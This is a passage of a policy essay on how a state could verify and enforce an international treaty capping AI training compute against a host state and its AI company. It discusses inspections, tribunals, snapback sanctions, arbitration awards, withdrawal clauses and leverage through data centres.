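*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to establish where chips are. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology but does need the host state's permission. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips.

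One proposal for showing how much computation C used is for C to register what its chips had done and for verifiers to re-run samples of that work in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the declared work accounted for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few would be left for a forbidden run.

A strict compute limit may be safer, but a breach is much harder to prove because the records of chip use must be more accurate. According to the draft treaty's commentary, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At that rate, reaching the draft's ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take roughly 270,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so C could hide a forbidden run in less than 4% of the total. The same data centre would need all its chips for about three years to reach Forethought's higher threshold of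 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips, which log what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

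They found plausible ways to make all six work, but the three technical ones are unfinished. Engineers still need to build tamper-proof server enclosures, small computing clusters that rival states can jointly guard, and tests that catch code or data designed to fool a re-run. Until then, a determined state could probably evade the technical methods. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most of the methods they review need years of research, although a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips might take less than two years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort.

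For now, P would have to rely mainly on people, and one engineer with copies of C's logs might be more useful to it than any sensor. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but their success depends on how many employees know about the run and how loyal they are. The draft treaty would help by voiding confidentiality agreements that prevent staff from reporting violations and by having the parties offer those staff asylum.

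Outside auditors could be another source of evidence. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. An auditor's report would suit a tribunal because both sides could question the auditor. But P would have to be entitled to see the report, and under the White House pact of September 2026, the auditors' reports go to committees of the companies' own boards.

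The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability. Daley accepts part of this objection. A model can gain abilities without another training run by spending longer reasoning about each answer, so computing power will not remain a good measure forever. The objection matters more to the people drafting the limit than to P in court, because once H has agreed to a number, P only has to prove that C exceeded it.

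### Secret evidence and refused inspections

P or an ally may learn of the run by intercepting C's messages or recruiting someone inside the company. If P shows this material to a tribunal, H will normally see it too and can then close off the source. If P shows only a summary, the judges cannot test it. Baker and colleagues list this weakness, noting that intelligence is harder for third parties to verify.

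Even evidence that a government is willing to show may not persuade a court. In 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, near Kuwait. The United States blamed Iran and later offered the ICJ satellite images of the alleged launch site. In 2003 the Court found them too unclear and held that the United States had not proved its case.

Councils can be more receptive. In February 1993 the head of the IAEA showed its Board American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The Board demanded access within a month. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. The photographs only had to justify an inspection, not prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, because the Board could base its finding on the refusal.

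An AI treaty could work the same way. Baker and colleagues note that it could treat a refusal as a sign of a real violation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. P would then have to prove only that inspectors arrived and H turned them away. Who can order an inspection therefore matters a great deal, because H cannot be at fault for refusing one that nobody ordered.

### Inspections under the draft treaty

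Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets any party request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus, so if H is the United States, it can veto the search of C's data centre and never has to refuse the inspectors.

Once the Council has approved an inspection, H must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. It would be difficult to remove thousands of chips in that time, but deleting logs is much easier, and the officials will not notice if someone sends a model out over the network. The draft should therefore require C to preserve its records from the moment P makes its request.

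H must also approve the inspectors, who come from lists agreed in advance and may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. They report to the Council. The technical staff must share everything they receive with the United States and China, but P gets only what the Council considers appropriate. P could request an inspection, be right about the breach, and still lack the evidence to prove it elsewhere.

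The draft allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. Such quotas are political compromises. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

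### Has anyone used a challenge inspection?

The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within twelve hours to stop it. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in April 1997.

Lack of capacity does not explain this. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections under the convention by June 2014, nearly all of them routine. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, also completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001.

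Governments probably hold back from requesting inspections for several reasons. They have to name a site and explain their suspicion, which may expose a source. The host can take about five days from the first notice to let inspectors in, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection. It could make the accusation in public without having to prove anything.

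*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. Inspectors might have established what the sites contained, but an inspection could not have punished Syria, which the allies also wanted to do.

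The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred cheating in the convention's early years, but it loses force the longer nobody carries it out. P would do better with inspectors who are already on site, since sending them doesn't require an accusation. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). The draft applies this idea to approved training runs by stationing American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.

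Any inspectorate also needs money. The OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The inspectorate under the AI draft would be more exposed to missed payments, because only the Council's members, initially two, fund the regular budget. H could hamper the inspectors by withholding its contribution, without refusing any of their requests.

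### How long would a decision take?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, counts a task as one AI can complete if a model succeeds half the time, and mostly uses software tasks. The last column of the table applies that doubling rate to four kinds of proceedings.

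| Procedure | Typical time from first filing | Examples | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ interim order | One day to ten weeks | LaGrand, one day; The Gambia v. Myanmar, ten weeks | Fewer than one |
| ICJ judgment | Two to five years, sometimes more | Nicaragua v. United States, just over two years; the Danube dam, just over four | 7 to 17 |
| Trade panel report | One and a half to five years | Qatar's complaint against Saudi Arabia, 20 months; China's against the US steel tariffs, 56 months | 5 to 17 |
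| Investment award | Three to five years, sometimes more | CMS v. Argentina, under four years; the Mauritian shareholders in Devas, eight | 10 to 17 |

If the trend held, the length of task the best models can do would double ten times during a three-year case, an increase of about a thousandfold. If the best models could do a day's work when P filed its claim, the best models at the time of the judgment could do about four years' work. The model in dispute would be long out of date, and the judgment would come too late to prevent any harm P feared from it.

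The trend may not hold for three years, and a working treaty would slow it, since the parties would have agreed to limit training. The comparison is therefore too pessimistic if most companies comply. It fits better if C's run is one of many, or if H has stopped enforcing the limit. Even without further progress, C would finish its run long before a tribunal gave judgment.

Councils and inspectors are not necessarily faster. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the OPCW can send investigators in under 24 hours. After the Douma attack, however, its team took two weeks to reach the site. The OPCW's staff did not issue a finding against the Syrian government for the March 2017 attacks elsewhere in the country until April 2020. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this finding as the first time the staff had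 formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The OPCW's members took away Syria's vote a year later, four years after the attacks.

Delay matters less for money claims, because a tribunal can add interest. In breach two, P could wait four years for the value of its shares, but its hospitals needed their service in less than four weeks.

### Faster procedures

Interim orders are the quickest remedy that courts already offer, and they require less proof, since P would need to show only a plausible right and an urgent risk. The ICJ took eighteen days to rule on Ukraine's request against Russia in March 2022. Whether that is fast enough again depends on the limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over a day. Even 100,000 of them would need nearly four months to reach a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which leaves time for an order.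 A company that breaks the lower limit may also keep training far beyond it, so a late order could still stop the most dangerous part of the run.

A standing panel would save the months that states spend choosing arbitrators. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea shows how quickly permanent judges can work on a narrow question. When a country detains a foreign ship for certain offences, such as illegal fishing, its flag state can ask the tribunal to order the ship's release on payment of a bond. The tribunal must hold a hearing within about two weeks and rule within two weeks after that. In 1997, it decided its first case, over a tanker that Guinea had seized, in three weeks. The judges do not decide whether the ship broke the law. An AI panel could likewise decide only whether C must pause, and leave responsibility and compensation for later.

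Investors can sometimes get an even faster ruling. Some investment treaties offer arbitration under the rules of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, which say an emergency arbitrator should decide within five days. In 2014 one such arbitrator told Moldova not to force an investor to sell its bank shares while the dispute continued. This could help P keep its 5% of C in breach two, if its treaty with H allowed such arbitration.

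Fixed deadlines work only if missing them has a consequence. Under WTO rules, a panel should report within nine months of its creation, but the panel on China's steel complaint took four years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can ask for a special session of all the parties if the convention's Council has not resolved the state's doubts within 60 days, which at least moves the dispute to another body. The AI treaty could let an inspection go ahead unless its own Council votes against it within a day, with H excluded from the vote. That rule, too, would need a larger Council than the draft's.

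A presumption of breach would save the most time. If H refused access, or if C's unaccounted-for chip-hours were enough to exceed the limit, the panel would assume a violation until H disproved it. This is reasonably fair, since H and C hold the records. But H may have an honest reason to withhold them. Logs that reveal a forbidden run can also reveal C's methods or the work of H's intelligence agencies. Daley describes how this can become a vicious circle. One side fears spying and discloses less, so the other grows more doubtful and demands more, which increases the fear. He proposes designing the monitoring to show whether a party has complied while revealing as little else as possible, and to let the inspected state check what was revealed. He does not claim that anyone can yet do this against a hostile government.

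### The cost of a mistake

Quick decisions rest on thinner evidence and will more often be wrong. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, but the United States refused to apologise. If a panel had applied a presumption of breach before the search, it would have wrongly ruled against China.

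Even accurate monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose H has 200 monitored data centres and a monthly test flags 1% of the innocent ones. The test would produce about 24 false alarms a year, more than the draft's quota of inspections. The inspectors would have to ignore some alarms, and H could hope that these included any alarm raised by a real breach.

A panel should require less proof for steps that H and C can easily reverse. A credible tip could be enough to make C preserve its logs, and unexplained chip-hours could justify a two-week pause. The panel should see the logs, or hear H explain why they are missing, before it orders C to delete a model or H to surrender hardware.

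A mistaken pause still costs money. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would cost C about $67 million, and the delay might cost it more if a competitor released a model first. The treaty could require P to put up a bond, as the flag state does in the shipping cases. P owns 5% of C, which is worth $1.4 trillion, so it could pledge a small part of its shares. A government with no stake in C might need a common fund to cover the bond. Otherwise, only rich countries could afford to ask for a pause.

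## Can a ruling be enforced against a powerful state, or one that withdraws?

International tribunals have no police force, so if the ICJ orders H to stop C's training run, or arbitrators award P's fund $70 billion for its shares, H may refuse to comply. The UN Charter obliges every member to comply with ICJ judgments in cases to which it is a party, and it lets the winning state ask the Security Council to enforce them. But the United States and China, the most likely hosts, can each veto the Council's measures. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment.

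### How Nicaragua won and collected nothing

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984 for supporting the Contras and mining Nicaraguan ports. A month later the Court ordered the United States to stop restricting access to the ports. The mining did stop, but probably more because of Congress than the Court, since the Senate had already voted 84 to 12 against funding it. In January 1985, after the Court had decided that it could hear the case, the United States announced that it would take no further part, according to the Court's summary of the proceedings, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*.

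On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to three that the United States must end its breaches of international law against Nicaragua and make reparation for the harm. In October President Reagan signed a law giving another $100 million to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* lists two votes, on 31 July and 28 October. Both times eleven members voted in favour, three abstained and the United States vetoed the draft. The October draft called only for full and immediate compliance with the judgment. The General Assembly made the same call six days later, but it cannot compel compliance.

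The claim for compensation lasted longer. Nicaragua filed its calculation of the damage in March 1988, and the United States did not respond. In February 1990 Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinista government that had brought the case. The United States lifted its trade embargo and promised the new government about $300 million in aid. In September 1991 Nicaragua told the Court that it renounced any further right of action. *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (1992) notes that Nicaragua's letter cited agreements with the United States on economic and technical development.

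Daniel Ortega, who led the Sandinista government in the 1980s, later returned to power. In June 2023 his government told the UN that Nicaragua had never waived the debt, which it put at more than $12 billion, according to EFE's *Nicaragua demands a “historic debt” of more than US$12 billion*. This is hard to argue because the International Court of Justice's 1991 order closing the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, records the renunciation.

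P's claim could end similarly. If H ignored the judgment for five years and then offered a new government in P cheap access to C's models, that government might well drop the case. The judgment would still have had some value to P, because P could trade it for that access.

Even if P won an ICJ order to stop C's run, American courts would probably not enforce it against C. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. But in 2008 the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without legislation from Congress, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August.

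### Turning the veto around

Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, included a way to restore sanctions that no veto could block. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If any party to the deal notified the Council that another was seriously failing to perform, the Council had 30 days to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. Unless it voted to do so, the old sanctions returned automatically (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Under this rule, known as snapback, a permanent member could bring sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

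On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and Britain notified the UN Security Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. A resolution to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted received four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal by six months also received only four. The sanctions returned on 28 September, along with the UN's ban on Iranian uranium enrichment.

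Russia and China have refused to recognise the result. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their main procedural argument, that the Europeans skipped the deal's own dispute procedure. That procedure ran through a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board, and could take 50 days. The Europeans had once made the same argument against Iran. Russia and China also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions lapsed with it.

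Russia and China can weaken the sanctions without winning this argument. The committee that supervises the sanctions includes every Council member and works by consensus, so either state can stop it from naming new targets or even agreeing on an agenda. The Council never appointed the panel of experts that was supposed to report violations. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it (Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

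The economic effect also looked modest at first. *Sanctions without shock* (Kozhanov, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Iran had increased the discount on its oil from $3–6 a barrel to $8–10. But Kozhanov expected export volumes to hold up, because about 90% of the oil went to China through covert channels that earlier American sanctions had forced Iran to build. The war that began the following month makes this forecast hard to check. Snapback also did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran announced that it would suspend a new inspection arrangement with the IAEA, and in September 2026 the agency's board referred it to the Security Council again (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

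An AI treaty could copy the voting rule from Iran's snapback. That rule restored earlier sanctions, but H would have none to restore, so the treaty would have to list the penalties in advance. For example, the parties might agree to stop selling H chipmaking equipment 30 days after a complaint unless the governing council voted to wait. If the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft were reversed in this way, so that delaying penalties required consensus, the United States would need China's vote to delay penalties against itself.

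A rival could then trigger penalties on weak evidence. Requiring a technical panel to find the complaint credible would reduce this risk, provided that H could not veto the panel's members. The treaty should give the same protection to the budget and appointments of whoever monitors the penalties, since that is where Russia and China have done most of their damage.

P would also have to remain a party. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran deal, and thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members rejected the attempt.

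### Why Yukos's shareholders have a $65 billion award and little to show for it

P's fund could ask national courts to enforce an award of money, instead of going to the Security Council. Under the 1958 New York Convention, more than 170 countries agree to enforce foreign arbitration awards, subject to a short list of exceptions. ICJ judgments have no comparable network of national courts to enforce them, so in breach two the fund may be able to collect money more easily than P itself.

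Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer until the authorities broke it up in the mid-2000s. Three companies that had owned most of its shares began arbitration in 2005 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had expropriated Yukos and ordered Russia to pay the three companies $50 billion. A Dutch court annulled the awards in 2016, an appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then interest had raised the total to more than $65 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia’s final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025).

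The Dutch rulings made the awards final, but the shareholders still had to get them recognised wherever Russia had property. A court that recognises an award accepts that the debt is valid and can treat the award much like one of its own judgments. Russia argued in London that state immunity protected it even from recognition. The English Court of Appeal disagreed in 2025, because the Dutch courts had already decided that Russia had agreed to arbitrate. In March 2026 a judge dismissed Russia's other objections and allowed the shareholders to enforce everything except about $50 million in legal costs (BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026)).

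Russia has appealed, and in October 2026 the Court of Appeal made it deposit nearly £1 million, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. That month, a federal court in Washington was considering whether to pause the shareholders' American case until an appeal court had decided a similar one.

Seizing a state's property, which lawyers call execution, is a separate step, and states have stronger immunity from it. Creditors can generally take only property that a state uses for commercial purposes. Embassies and warships are off limits, and many countries also protect central bank reserves. Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026) reports that two of the Yukos shareholders are nonetheless asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets held at Euroclear, a securities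 depository in Brussels. Most of the Russian money there is central bank reserves, which EU sanctions have also frozen.

Russia had paid nothing by late 2026, more than twenty years after the arbitration began, and the shareholders had announced no significant recovery from its assets.

Other creditors have also struggled to collect. In Finland, three claims against Russia and Gazprom add up to more than €25 billion, according to Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026). The Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz, which is owed €4.9 billion of this, had frozen property worth just over €35 million, less than 1% of its claim.

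The United States normally pays its debts, so P's fund might never need to seize anything. If it did, it would find that most American government property abroad is diplomatic or military, and so hard to seize. C's data centre in P's territory looks more promising, but it belongs to C, and courts usually refuse to make a company pay its government's debts unless the government controls it closely enough. In 2018 an American judge let the Canadian mining company Crystallex pursue shares that Venezuela's state oil company held in the parent of Citgo, an American refiner, because Venezuela had treated the oil company as part of itself. Taking over C might therefore expose C's foreign property to H's creditors. The data centre would probably be immune, however, if H's armed forces were using it.

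A better solution is to collect the money before there is a dispute. When the United States and Iran set up a tribunal in 1981 to hear claims left over from the Iranian revolution, they put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money in a security account, and Iran promised to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants received more than $2 billion through the tribunal. H could pay a similar deposit into a bank in a third country when P's fund invests. The deposit could realistically cover the cost of moving P's hospitals to another model, but not the full $70 billion of P's shares.

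### A court that cannot sit

A government that expects to lose can also disable the tribunal. The WTO's members appoint the seven judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, and the United States has blocked appointments since 2017, under three administrations. It complains that the judges ignored their deadlines and invented obligations that members had never accepted. Some other governments support these complaints, but few endorse the American response. An appeal needs three judges, and since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few to hear one.

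The WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore file an appeal that no one will hear, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. The United States did this with the steel rulings in January 2023. Indonesia had done the same a month earlier, after losing to the EU over its ban on nickel exports.

In 2020 a group of WTO members including the EU, China, Canada and Brazil agreed to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators. Japan and Britain have since joined, and the group now has more than fifty members, counting each EU country. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that had stopped owners of telecoms patents from suing abroad. The arrangement can therefore produce a ruling against a great power, but only one that has joined, and the United States has not.

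P should make sure that an AI tribunal can exist without H's cooperation. Its judges could stay in office until the parties replace them, and an outside official could fill a vacancy after 60 days, much as in Intelsat's arbitrations.

### Permission to retaliate is worth little to Antigua

Even a working WTO can only let the winner of a dispute suspend trade benefits worth about as much as those it has lost, and cannot make the loser change its laws. The dispute between Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, and the United States shows how little suspending benefits may achieve.

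Antigua had built an online gambling industry with many American customers. It told the WTO that American enforcement had reduced the industry from about 3,000 employees in 1999 to fewer than 500 in 2003. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had not justified its restrictions, partly because an American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States left the restrictions in place.

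Antigua then asked to retaliate. Normally it would have restricted American services or goods, but nearly half its imports came from the United States, and it bought less than 0.02% of American exports. A tariff would have raised prices for Antiguans while barely affecting American exporters. In December 2007, arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion, and the United States had proposed $500,000.

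The WTO gave its final authorisation in January 2013, and the United States warned that using it would be government-sanctioned piracy. Antigua has never used it, although thirteen years of the permitted amount would come to more than $270 million. Antigua depends on American tourists, so it has good reasons to avoid a dispute over copyright.

Brazil had more success with a similar threat. After it won a case against American cotton subsidies, arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection for American patents and copyrights as well as raise tariffs. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to help Brazilian cotton farmers if Brazil did not retaliate. Brazil was too large a market for American companies to ignore, but the United States still mostly paid it to tolerate the subsidies instead of ending them.

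If P depended on C's models, its position would be closer to Antigua's. Blocking C's products would hurt P's own hospitals first. Suspending protection for C's patents and copyrights would harm the hospitals less, but it would not give P the models' weights, which C keeps secret.

### Can H leave before P collects?

H might avoid the ruling by leaving the treaty. Most of the comparable treaties in Finke's survey allow a party to leave after giving notice. Arms control treaties usually require the departing party to cite "extraordinary events" that have endangered its "supreme interests", but that party decides for itself whether events meet this standard.

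| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | None | Japan, at the end of 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
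| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | None | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months, extended during war | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

For a treaty that caps training compute, Finke recommends allowing withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest frontier data centre so far, which took about four months to build. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to reach the limit and began building a data centre, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

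The argument works well for a member responding to an outsider, but P mainly fears that H will leave. H could use the notice period to assemble chips and data, then start training the day the period ended. If 100,000 H100 chips then took nearly four months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, P would have about eight months' warning before the model was finished, or less if H used more chips. P would therefore want a longer notice period for states that host frontier companies, and inspectors who stay until it expires.

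A notice period may do little to keep a state in a treaty, as North Korea showed. In March 1993, while refusing an inspection the IAEA had demanded, it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice in June with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. Many governments reject this claim and still consider North Korea a party. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea kept its weapons.

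Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty has no future obligations under it but remains responsible for earlier breaches. But the injured state still needs a court that can hear its claim, so it may have to file quickly. In November 2012, days after the ICJ awarded Nicaragua a large area of the Caribbean Sea, Colombia gave a year's notice that it was leaving the treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. Nicaragua filed a new case one day before the notice expired. In 2022 the Court ruled that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights, and it took into account incidents that happened after Colombia left.

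Investment treaties often go further, with clauses that protect existing investments for years after a party leaves. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty and applied it provisionally until 2009, but never ratified it. The treaty protects investments made in Russia before then for another twenty years. P could ask for a similar clause covering its shares and its access to models that C had already released. But H is unlikely to accept twenty more years of a training limit after deciding that its supreme interests require it to leave.

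### Why governments often obey anyway

Nicaragua and Yukos are famous partly because they are unusual. Lawyers who have reviewed the ICJ's record generally find that states carry out most of its judgments in substance, though sometimes late. Libya had fought a war with Chad over the Aouzou Strip, but it withdrew its troops within four months of losing the case in February 1994. Nigeria, which is far stronger than Cameroon, eventually handed over the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula after a 2002 judgment.

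Great powers sometimes comply too. In December 2003 President Bush lifted tariffs on steel less than a month after the WTO's Appellate Body had ruled against them. The EU was preparing duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including Florida's citrus fruit, and a presidential election was a year away. The United States ignored the WTO's steel rulings of 2022, and its appeal prevented the winning states from getting permission to retaliate. Much else had changed in American politics by then, but the contrast suggests that the United States complied in 2003 largely because the WTO could authorise costly retaliation.

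Governments have other reasons to obey. A state that complies with rulings against it can expect others to comply with the ones it wins, and finds it easier to make its next agreement. Domestic groups may want compliance, as exporters did in 2003. A leader can also cite a ruling to justify a concession that would otherwise look weak.

The high rate of compliance offers limited reassurance, because states choose which disputes they let a court decide. Many ICJ cases concern borders that both sides want settled, and governments often promise only what they already expected to do. Compliance is worse when the stakes are high. China rejected a 2016 award against its claims in the South China Sea and has kept the artificial islands it built there. A limit on frontier training would require H to give up something it considers vital, so its case is closer to China's than to Nigeria's.

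### What if AI gives the host a decisive lead?

Finke expects reputation to be the main restraint on great powers. Reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. If H's models could design its chips, run its factories and replace most imported services, H would have less to lose from other countries' distrust.

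Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme case. If self-improving AI progressed very rapidly, the first project to build AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The project might, for example, automate over 99% of the economy and disarm other militaries without bloodshed. The paper calls these examples speculative and acknowledges that bottlenecks may slow progress and let competitors catch up.

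In that world, H would lose several reasons to comply at once. It would not need P's goodwill for another treaty, could absorb any sanctions and would have little interest in a court that might someday rule in its favour. Domestic pressure could last longer, since shareholders and judges in H would still have their own reasons to object to a seizure of C. But that pressure would help P only where their interests matched P's, and American shareholders might be happy to see foreigners excluded.

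Evidence from the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons is mixed. In August 1946, the same month that the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American nuclear technology, the United States accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, with some exceptions. It then helped create the GATT and NATO while its monopoly lasted. A dominant country may therefore accept rules on trade and defence because it wants partners, yet still break a promise to share the technology that makes it dominant. P would be asking H to keep that kind of promise.

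A smaller or temporary lead would leave H with more to lose. Forethought notes that other countries might threaten war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain to gain access to the leader's model weights. These threats are more credible before H has a decisive lead. P's legal remedies are also weaker after that point, so P should insist that penalties begin automatically and that H pay its deposits early, while H still needs something from the other parties.

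## What recourse works without a court or the other side's consent?

P is in a stronger position if it already holds something H needs when a dispute begins. This could be a data centre, a key that C's chips need to keep running, a part that chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere, or H's money in a neutral bank. H has to agree to some of these arrangements at the start, but P can use them later without permission from H or a judge.

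### Data centres on P's soil

Bostrom proposes spreading a significant portion of an AI company's data centres across several countries, as far as security allows, to make the company harder to expropriate. If those countries seized the data centres, H's loss would depend on how much of C's computing power is abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If C's sites follow the same pattern, all the other governments together could take about a quarter of its capacity, and P alone could take far less.

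The hardware would not make up for P's losses. At about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost $3.1 billion new, less than 5% of P's $70 billion stake in C. An analysis in Just Security argues that countries hosting data centres will mostly rent out low-value infrastructure for someone else's valuable intellectual property.

P would also have to run the site, and large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. In many countries the people who handle such faults work for American companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 56% by value. Domestic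 operators accounted for 11% of the total value. These are rough estimates, since the data end in 2024 and more than a third of the value had no identified operator. But they suggest that H could often respond to a seizure by ordering the operator to withdraw its staff and lock P out of the management software. P should therefore insist on a domestic operator before the site opens.

The site would be much more useful to P with a copy of the model's weights. P's hospitals could then continue as before, whereas without a working copy P could run only open models on the captured chips. The copy would fall behind, since on METR's trend the best models elsewhere could handle tasks about ten times as long after a year, but a hospital mainly needs its existing service to keep working. However, C can encrypt its weights so that they are readable only inside the chips, and it can delete them remotely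 if it sees the seizure coming.

C would be reluctant to hand over a copy that P could resell or strip of its safeguards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible solution called controlled deployment. C would send the model to specially secured chips that P owned. P could use it privately, and C could not take it back, but P could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. C would have to deliver the model before any dispute, because H could later forbid the delivery with an export control.

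The conflict over Nexperia shows the strength and limits of local assets. China's export ban put pressure on the Dutch government because Nexperia made wafers in Europe but packaged most of its chips in China. However, Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its main Chinese plant, which then had to find other suppliers. P would likewise have to find other suppliers of spare parts and new chips.

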